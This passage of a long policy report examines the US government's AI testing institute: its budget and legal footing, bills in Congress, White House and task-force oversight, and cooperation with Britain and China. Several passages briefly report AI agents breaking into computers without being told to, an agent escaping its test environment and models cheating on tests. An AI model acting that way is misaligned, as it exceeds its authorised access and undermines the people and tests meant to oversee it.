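Comparisons with UK AISI differ for the same reason. The Associated Press reports that the institute has about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer writes that UK AISI has almost six times the institute's funding. The two accounts roughly agree on UK AISI's budget, which would be about $80 million if the institute has $10 million and the first ratio is used, or almost $90 million if it has $15 million and the second is used.

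Staff numbers are less clear. Transformer reported only that UK AISI had more than three times as many people as the US institute, and the Associated Press mentioned departures from the US institute without saying how many.

The Action Plan alone named the institute in 16 recommendations. An equal split of $15 million would have given each less than $1 million a year, for work as different as testing frontier models and writing standards for secure data centers. The institute had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which suggests that it can afford testing on this budget, partly because companies supply the models and other agencies lend experts. The shortage of money may have more effect on the work around the tests, such as finishing guidance for developers or helping them keep hackers out.

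### What it means to have no statute

Congress has never passed a law establishing the institute, so developers can refuse its tests and, as Transformer notes, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is "legally obliged to listen" to the results. If the institute found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, its staff could warn the developer and their own superiors, but another official would have to use a different power to stop the release, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic.

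A commerce secretary could also close the institute with an order to NIST. The appropriation offers little protection because "up to" $10 million sets only a maximum, so a secretary could presumably spend much less without breaking the law. But closing the office would draw opposition from its supporters in both parties.

A law that only established the institute would make it harder to abolish, but companies could still refuse tests and officials could still ignore the results. Congress would have to add provisions to change that.

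### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would give the institute a permanent legal basis:

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senators Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn | Representative Obernolte | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan |
| Money for the institute | No figure reported | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million |
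| Place in government | NIST | NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce, outside NIST |
| New duty on developers | None reported | None reported | Have a licensed auditor |
| Last known step | Introduced on 26 February 2026 | Approved by a House committee on 25 June 2026 | Discussion draft, not introduced by July 2026 |

The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) has two Democratic and two Republican sponsors. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but never became law. According to MeriTalk, the 2026 bill would direct NIST to develop teams that attack and defend AI systems and would require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats involving AI. It would also make it easier for the government to hire technical experts. Much of the rest concerns research and competition, including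 prizes, public datasets and a coalition with allies on standards. China could join the coalition only if it met certain trade conditions.

The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced further, with unanimous approval from the House Science Committee. It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI. Because the name would be set by law, a commerce secretary could not change it.

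According to Transformer, the bill's $20 million a year is the most that House rules allowed, because such bills can't give an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" for the institute's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew exactly how much the institute needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supports a higher budget and promised to work on the number.

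The bill would authorize $120 million over six years, about what UK AISI gets in a year and a half. Congress would still have to appropriate the money and could provide less. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the institute could then do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the institute would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The proposed $100 million would give the institute slightly more money than its British counterpart has. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Transformer reported that most Democrats found this provision too broad, which "all but killed" the draft's chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to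 pass parts of it separately.

None of the three proposals is known to have advanced since the summer. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses. Lawmakers returned for a final session in November, and Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*.

The change of control may help the Senate bill if its sponsors reintroduce it, because Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to become chair. The unanimous House vote suggests that both parties would still support a permanent legal basis for the institute. A power to demand models from developers seems much further off, since even the most ambitious of these proposals relies on private auditors.

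### Should the institute leave NIST?

The AI Security and Innovation Act would require a study of moving the institute to another part of Commerce or making it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, according to Transformer's sources.

They argue that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning people about a profitable product. Other departments also have resources that the institute lacks. The Energy Department, for example, has its own laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Pentagon has expertise in military uses of AI, and the State Department in diplomacy.

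But each alternative has drawbacks. The Pentagon is a large customer for AI, so its testers might confuse a model's usefulness to soldiers with its danger to the public. The Energy Department is a stronger candidate, but much of its relevant experience is in nuclear weapons, and hacking and biology would remain central to the institute's work. The State Department would be a strange place for a technical laboratory. Moving the institute to any of them would probably also mean renegotiating its agreements with developers, which could interrupt testing.

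Companies are used to dealing with NIST, and they may cooperate more readily with an agency that cannot punish them. Through TRAINS, the institute can also use some of the Department of Energy's expertise without moving to that department. These are good reasons to keep the institute at NIST as long as its main job is voluntary testing.

The case for moving the institute would be stronger if Congress told it to license auditors, because an office that could revoke licenses would fit badly in a non-regulatory agency. But a new office elsewhere in Commerce would still answer to the commerce secretary, so the conflict between safety and growth would remain.

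Industry may also take over some of the work. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an independent, industry-led body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, AI companies promised to use outside auditors. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing would play if companies also hired their own evaluators.

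The institute would still have a role, because companies can restrict the evaluators they hire or stop using them. Companies can also refuse to work with the institute, but it doesn't depend on them for money. It could also check whether private auditors get the same results.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs:

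- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members of the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. These reports do not name Lutnick or anyone from the institute. The public lists may be incomplete, but if they are accurate, the government's main civilian testing office is not represented in the group that will recommend how to oversee AI.

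The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Within 120 days, it must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

The report will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. The Force's charter directs it to examine how AI companies notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and whether the law should require them to do so. Such a requirement would give testers information they now get only if a company chooses to share it. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force will also recommend stronger federal responses "under existing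 authorities", which suggests that officials hope to act without much new legislation.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted the charter and commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside advisers, as RedState (2026) reports. The council will examine three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses;
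- "model control and accountability".

All these areas overlap with the institute's work. The third is close to system autonomy, which Biden assigned to the institute and Lutnick left out of its duties. The advisers could use the institute's unpublished test results, but it is not known whether they have asked for them.

The Force has also taken up the September accord. Company representatives met government officials in early December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says the companies promised to hire outside auditors and set up internal monitoring teams by the end of 2026. They want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are keeping the accord. The institute has no reported role in this, although it is the obvious office to judge the quality of the audits.

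Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and he points to how financial regulators manage risk. Critics doubt that a task force is enough. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the Great American AI Act, said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. She has a point, because a president can dissolve the Force at any time, as he can the institute. But the Force has far more political influence than the institute, because its members run departments and can act on its advice themselves.

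Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects that putting Clayton and Michael in charge presents model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's consumer-protection agency and the planned chapter on civil liberties partly address this objection. However, Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating models. An intelligence official now leads the group that will advise on those evaluations.

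### Answering informally to the White House

White House influence over the institute was growing well before November, when the Associated Press reported that staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, to help manage the institute, according to a report in The Information, relayed by Reuters and published by CNA. The halt to publication came in June, and the plan to move three senior officials to the White House came in October.

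The Associated Press based its account on two anonymous former officials and did not identify the White House office. The account is probably broadly right, because it is consistent with The Information's report, which cites a current White House official and a senior Commerce official.

The White House official justified the October plan by saying that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Events in 2026 partly support this argument. The institute had little influence on the Fable shutdown, and the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a program launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. Staff who speak to the President's advisers every week could warn them about a dangerous model sooner. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the institute might become more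 prominent and perhaps get more money.

Critics fear that political appointees could tone down findings. Appointees could also exaggerate a finding to punish a company they dislike, which is easy to imagine given the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Developers might share less with testers if they thought the results would go straight to officials in a dispute with them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public interest.

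An informal arrangement is especially risky because nobody has to write down who gave an instruction. If a White House adviser told a tester to drop a biology test, Raman would still be legally responsible for the office but might not know about it. Congress would also have more trouble working out whom to question.

The critics are right about the risk, but bringing the institute back fully under Commerce would not remove it. Lutnick is a political appointee too, and he used the institute's results to promote American AI. A written rule would do more to protect the staff. It could let the White House receive every result and request specific tests, but leave scoring and report wording to the institute.

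The arrangement also depends on who holds a few jobs. Trump removed Cairncross as National Cyber Director in November because he lacked the credentials for the role, according to a person quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. Clayton is also acting director until the Senate confirms Davies, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

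It is not publicly known whether the three institute officials have moved. If the October plan still applies, they would report to Kratsios and Clayton. Clayton would then supervise some of the government's main AI testers while running the intelligence agencies and leading the group that advises Trump on AI policy.

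## Working with foreign governments on AI testing and risk

The State Department normally handles American diplomacy, and Biden told it in the 2024 memorandum to write a strategy on international AI norms. But the Treasury led the American side when formal talks with China on AI risks began in September 2026. The institute also had its own contacts with foreign testing offices, mainly UK AISI. Britain is the only country with which the institute is publicly known to have exchanged results of national-security tests.

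### The State Department's strategy on AI norms

Section 5 of the memorandum gave the State Department 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to produce the strategy. The department had to coordinate with the Pentagon, Commerce, Homeland Security, the US mission to the United Nations and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Biden wanted the strategy to cover relations with allies, offer guidance on dealing with competitors, and explain how to work in the UN, the Group of 7 (G7) and technical organizations.

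It also had to promote shared definitions and standards that were as consistent as possible with a long list of existing texts, including the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the OECD's AI principles, a political declaration on military AI and Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked the order 32 days before the deadline, so American diplomats would have had to promote abroad a policy that their president had just rejected.

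It is unclear whether the State Department finished the strategy. Biden did not require the department to publish it, so the department could have sent it to the White House without the public knowing. The department's first yearly report to the President, due on 21 July 2025, should settle the question, because it had to cover all of the department's work under the memorandum. The UN mission and USAID owed similar reports, but the administration closed USAID as a separate agency three weeks before they were due.

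The strategy was not meant as a way to share test results with foreign governments. The institute could share its findings with other agencies where appropriate, possibly including the State Department, but Biden did not tell diplomats to pass them on. In a separate item of the memorandum, on developing AI jointly with allies, he asked for ways to test the joint systems at the right level of classification. That item was about AI that the governments would use themselves.

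### The agreement with Britain

The institute and UK AISI have worked together under a memorandum of understanding since April 2024. NIST still listed the agreement in its March 2026 slides, in the same table row as the institute's agreements with AI developers and with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

The benefits in that row include "confidential sharing of evaluation results". NIST did not say which partners provide which benefits, and some benefits clearly do not come from every partner. For example, only a developer can waive its own terms of service. The slide therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the British agreement covers confidential results.

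The two institutes' published work is better evidence that they share test results. They evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 together, and they could hardly have written joint reports without seeing each other's results. It is not publicly known how much they tell each other about tests that neither publishes.

The agreement lets the American and British institutes divide the work, as they did in the 2024 tests. The American institute probably gains more because UK AISI has several times its budget. UK AISI can also publish its own findings, which became more valuable to outsiders after White House officials told the American institute to stop publishing.

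The institute leads only unclassified evaluations, so the two countries are unlikely to share secrets about weapons or foreign hackers under this agreement. Their defense and intelligence agencies would probably exchange those directly.

### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

On 20 November 2024, the Commerce and State departments opened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. According to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. Commerce supplied the technical staff through the US AI Safety Institute. The State Department co-hosted the meeting, but the rest of its role is less clear.

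The members agreed to study the risks of advanced AI, work toward common testing practices and find shared ways to interpret the results. They also adopted a statement that risk assessments should be "transparent" and "reproducible", among other things. Those two principles are hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of most American models, because it shares the results confidentially with the developer.

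The American and British institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre led the network's first joint test, which was on multilingual models. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and a country like Singapore is well placed to notice such failures. Joint tests can also help offices in different countries make their scores comparable. The participants must have shared results, but the test focused on language and is not known to have covered weapons or hacking.

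On the same day, the institute announced the TRAINS taskforce, which dealt with the most sensitive risks. The State Department has the most foreign contacts of any department, but it was not a founding member. The network's published aims are mostly about methods. If the taskforce found that a model could help someone grow a pathogen, its foreign partners would not automatically be told.

The meeting also produced commitments of more than $11 million from governments and philanthropic organizations for safety research, with a focus on detecting AI-generated content, according to SIIA (2024), a software industry association. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years, and USAID allocated $3.8 million for work in partner countries. USAID's closure makes it doubtful that all of the American money was spent as planned.

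SIIA also warned that doubts about the institute's future could make it hard for the United States to keep leading the network. Like the institute, the network later dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### The Action Plan's diplomatic recommendations

Biden had wanted American norms to match those of the G7, the OECD and the UN. The Action Plan lists the same three organizations among the bodies whose AI proposals worry the White House. The plan, according to the copy in AGORA, says that too many of these efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. A strategy that followed Biden's instructions would no longer have matched American policy by July 2025.

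Most of the plan's diplomatic recommendations are about exports:

| Recommendation | Departments named |
|---|---|
| Sell packages of American AI hardware, models and software abroad | Commerce runs the program; State and several trade and finance agencies help with deals |
| Argue in diplomatic and standards bodies for AI governance that favors innovation | State and Commerce |
| Develop and share measures to protect sensitive technology | Commerce and State, with the National Security Council, Energy and the National Science Foundation |
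| Write a technology diplomacy plan to get allies to adopt matching protections and export controls | State, with Commerce, the Pentagon and Energy |
| Get allies to adopt American export controls and keep adversaries out of their defense suppliers | Commerce and the Pentagon |
| Expand controls agreed among groups of countries, without relying only on treaty bodies | None |

The State Department leads only one of these by itself, the technology diplomacy plan. Writing the plan would technically satisfy the recommendation, but a better measure of success is whether allies adopt similar controls. The plan would be failing if a company in an allied country kept selling equipment to China that American companies are barred from selling there.

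None of the six recommendations mentions the institute. Its assignments to test American and foreign models appear elsewhere in the plan and don't include sharing results with allies. The White House wrote that working with allies would be "essential" for the international adoption of tools that screen orders for dangerous biological material, but the recommended actions on biosecurity don't assign that diplomatic work to any department.

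The institute can still share results with a friendly government if its agreements with developers allow it. It also has a broader diplomatic purpose. NIST lists shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" among its focus areas.

NIST writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it plans to submit to standards bodies for adoption. By March 2026 it had released outlines on testing AI systems and on documenting models and datasets. A standard takes longer to produce than a test report, but it can spread a method to countries that would never receive the institute's confidential results.

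### The dialogue with China

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate "communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the deal, which differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026". The Chinese statement also kept the term "AI", although the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence".

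Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the incident channel a priority in his meetings with Chinese officials, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported a few days before the announcement that the discussions took place alongside trade negotiations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as the leaders of a first AI dialogue that September.

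China's foreign ministry does not seem to run the talks either. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. American diplomats may have helped prepare the summit, but no public account gives the State Department a leading role in the dialogue.

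Bessent was a practical choice because he already negotiated with He Lifeng and his department helped design the government's framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The disadvantage is that a trade dispute could interrupt the channel, which both countries would need most when relations were bad. Such a dispute arose on 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the two presidents still met three days later and discussed AI safety.

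### Who would staff the incident channel?

As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). They had not defined an incident either.

AI agents can break into computers without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese government might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

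A phone call alone might not convince officials in Beijing. American officials would need to explain quickly what the agent had done, perhaps with logs from the developer, and someone in Beijing would have to be able to judge the explanation.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, he said. Triolo thought the US-China channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

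In the United States, the institute would be an obvious choice to host them, since it tests AI agents and already has contacts at the leading developers. No official is publicly known to have proposed this. Triolo's first condition is also not close to being met, because the Super Intelligence Force is still studying whether to recommend such a requirement.

There are reasons to keep the institute out of work with China. Lutnick has used the institute's evaluations of Chinese models to promote American AI, so Chinese officials might not see it as neutral. American companies might also share less with the institute if they feared that their confidential results could reach the Chinese government.

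Experts also disagree about how serious an incident would have to be to trigger use of the channel. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings and give officials more practice using the channel. But they would also have to admit more embarrassing failures to a rival, so Chan's threshold would be easier to agree on.

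### Could test results reach China?

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such testing is the institute's main work, so its staff would be useful in the talks, but they are not publicly known to have taken part.

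American officials could share best practices, such as how to stop a model from cheating on a test, without revealing how any American model had scored. Detailed results for an unreleased model would be much more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to find weaknesses to exploit.

An alert about an incident might have to include some test results, for example to explain how an agent had escaped its test environment. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used the channel, or whether either government has sent the other unpublished test results by any route. Chinese officials can read the evaluations the institute has published.

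### Did the November exchange take place?

Chinese negotiators had planned to discuss details in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. The topics included how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report one.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting includes a call by Xi for more communication on AI safety but does not mention a session of the new dialogue. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said that both leaders favored at least minimal safeguards and had not discussed definitions.

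Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so it would be hard to hold either side to it.

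The two governments kept their promise if a conversation between the presidents counts as an "exchange", but they seem to have planned a separate meeting of officials. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described the next dialogue as due in November. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, as part of their trade talks. It is not publicly known whether that meeting took place.

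A meeting could have succeeded with modest results, such as a named office on each side, an agreed definition of a serious incident and a trial alert. Even these results may have been ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

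## Whether the State Department's arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus took part

The main public documents on AI testing show no role for the State Department's arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus, and no president is publicly known to have asked them to take part. Their AI work mainly concerned rules for military use and a plan to use AI to detect biological weapons programs. However, some of the instructions on testing are secret or loosely worded, so the bureaus may have had a role that is not public.

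### The bureaus before and after the 2025 reorganization

In 2024, two State Department bureaus handled most of the department's arms-control and nonproliferation work. The Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS) negotiated arms-control agreements and checked whether countries complied with them. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) tried to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading.

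ADS had recently changed its name from the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Monniker Makeover for Arms Control Bureau* quotes the State Department's explanation that the new name reflected the bureau's role in "emerging security technologies and domains". AI is one such technology, so the bureau already had some claim to work on it.

Both bureaus had offices that dealt with biological weapons, as two former State Department officials, Schwartz and Wier (2025), pointed out in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*. The department also had a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, who coordinated its policy on AI and biotechnology. In 2024, the institute's staff could reasonably have asked either bureau or the envoy for advice on AI and pathogens.

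In July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio merged ADS and ISN into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN). DiNanno (2026), the official who oversees ACN, told a Senate committee in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the old bureaus were "often at odds with each other". According to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, the department had already reorganized its bureaus in this field four times since the late 1990s.

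Rubio also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) under the same under secretary. The 2025 plan, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, included cybersecurity and "the proliferation of artificial intelligence" among its subjects. The department formally launched the bureau in March 2026, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. Particle News' *state department launches bureau of emerging threats* lists five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment, and names Anny Vu as the senior official in charge.

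| Subject | Main office in 2024 | Main office since the reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-control treaties and compliance | ADS | ACN |
| Spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | ISN | ACN |
| AI as a security threat | Special envoy, with ADS on military AI | ET |

The Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) is now the State Department office most likely to want the institute's findings. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) reports that the bureau focuses on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, especially their use of technology for espionage or military advantage. DiNanno told the senators that ET leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. He wants it to promote American AI security as an international "gold standard" and to penalize adversaries who use AI maliciously.

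ET could do some of this with reports the institute has already published. For example, a diplomat trying to talk a friendly government out of using DeepSeek's models could cite the institute's finding that hackers could hijack those models much more easily than American ones. Citing the finding would not mean that ET had taken part in the tests.

### The declaration on military AI

DiNanno also claimed that the department previously "did not anticipate or respond to" the ways adversaries could turn new technology into weapons. This is too harsh, because the arms-control bureau was working on military AI well before the reorganization.

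Its best-known result was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the department presented at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They made political promises rather than treaty commitments, including to test military AI systems rigorously, to train the people who use them, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

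In the 2024 memorandum, Biden told the State Department to advance the declaration's measures through its strategy on international AI norms. ADS was the obvious office to write that part, but it is not publicly known whether the department finished the strategy.

The declaration covers a different kind of testing from the institute's. An army that follows it might check whether its software for recognizing tanks mistakes a school bus for one, while the institute checks whether someone could use a commercial model to hack a power company or make a weapon. ADS could therefore do all its work on the declaration without contacting the institute.

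DiNanno did not mention the declaration in his testimony. The hearing was about the reorganization, so this does not prove that the administration has abandoned the declaration. But he spoke enthusiastically about a newer project, on biological weapons, which suggests that the department's priorities had changed.

### The plan to look for biological weapons with AI

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no body that can confirm whether a country complies. A government can sign it and run a secret weapons program, as the Soviet Union did.

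In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI-based verification system for the treaty. DiNanno testified six months later that ACN was trying to make this system a reality "in the very near term", but he did not give a design, a budget or a date.

*The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in the personal newsletter Malone News, describes how such a system might work. AI could search public databases of genetic sequences for signs of engineering, and scientific papers and patents for research moving toward a weapon. It could also look for suspicious patterns in orders for DNA and laboratory equipment, and analysts could combine the results. This design is the essay's own, so it is a weak guide to what officials intend to build. The essay also reports that State Department officials have described specific uses at meetings in Geneva, and it predicted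 that the proposal would be a centerpiece of a 2026 review conference for the treaty.

False alarms would be a serious problem for any such system. Suppose that 5 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories secretly work on weapons. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would produce

5 × 0.9 = 4.5 correct alarms and 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 23 would be correct. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever weapons programs are rare. No diplomat could accuse a country of breaking a treaty on those odds, so people would have to investigate each alarm.

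Before anyone relied on the system, someone would also have to measure how often it was wrong and how easily a government could fool it. The institute would be well suited to this, since it measures how well AI systems perform and tries to trick them. DiNanno testified that ACN was working on the treaty "with other agencies" but did not name them. The institute may be one of them, though he said nothing to indicate that it is.

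Even if the institute does help with the project, that would not show that ACN takes part in the tests this report covers. ACN wants to use AI to find weapons programs, while the institute and its partners test whether AI models could help someone start one. The same biologists could be useful for both jobs, but an agency can do either without the other.

### What the documents on testing give State

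In the 2024 memorandum, Biden gave the State Department several tasks outside section 3.3, which covers model testing. It had to help bring foreign AI experts to the United States, encourage investment in AI technology, train its own staff, and issue rules for AI on its most sensitive computer systems. Its chief AI officer joined the Coordination Group, which dealt with the government's own use of AI. The department also had to help the Pentagon study which allies could develop AI jointly with the United States.

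Section 3.3 does not name the State Department. Biden often specified which office within a department should do a job. For testing, he named the institute within NIST, the National Nuclear Security Administration within Energy, and the AI Security Center within the NSA. At State, he named the chief AI officer but no bureau. The omission of the bureaus is therefore less likely to have been an oversight, at least in the unclassified text.

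The omission is a little surprising, because Section 5 of the memorandum cites past American work on regimes against the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI. It then calls for a diplomatic strategy from the State Department, but doesn't connect that strategy to the tests.

The State Department was not on the first list of TRAINS taskforce members, but its arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus could have joined later. NIST expected the taskforce to expand "across the federal government" and has not named the agencies that joined later.

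The institute's list of partners now includes the intelligence community, to which State's Bureau of Intelligence and Research belongs. Someone from State could therefore work with the institute without the department appearing on any list. But this bureau is separate from the arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus, and there is no public sign that it takes part either.

In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, summarizes the duties Lutnick gave the AI Safety Institute in his June 2025 statement. They include coordinating with the Pentagon, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community. State is again not listed, though the word "including" means the list may not be complete.

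The White House's Action Plan does name the State Department, but for exports, diplomacy and the protection of technology. According to AGORA's copy of the plan, the institute should evaluate frontier models with "other agencies with relevant expertise" in cyber and CBRNE risks. ACN would fit, since it works to enforce the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The plan also calls for "national security agencies" to help build evaluations, but it is unclear whether State counts as one.

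Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, paraphrases the plan's recommendation on frontier models as a job for the institute and agencies with expertise in biological risks. On that reading, ACN could take part, but the institute does not have to invite it.

| Document | What State was given | Role in testing models |
|---|---|---|
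| 2024 memorandum | Diplomatic strategy, yearly report, seat in the Coordination Group | None named; authors of one plan had to consult "other relevant agencies" |
| TRAINS announcement, November 2024 | Nothing | Not a first member; later members are unnamed |
| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Nothing | Not named among the institute's partners |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Exports, diplomacy, protection of technology | None named; "other agencies with relevant expertise" may join |
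| DiNanno's testimony, March 2026 | Describes ACN's work on the biological treaty and ET's work on AI threats | Not mentioned |

### A test that another country could mistake for weapons work

The arms-control bureaus would have been most clearly useful in Biden's plan for classified chemical and biological tests. Biden wanted the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute to consider, in the roadmap for these tests, how to keep them from being "misconstrued as offensive capability development".

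If the Energy Department wanted to know whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous bacterium, it could start by asking the model questions and having biologists judge the answers. Nobody would grow anything, so another country would find it hard to call the test weapons development.

But good written answers do not prove that a novice could follow them. The department might next give the model to volunteers in a secure laboratory and have them grow a harmless relative of the bacterium. The treaty permits biological work for protective purposes, so this experiment would probably be legal. But a foreign intelligence service could see it as a secret American laboratory using AI to practice producing germs.

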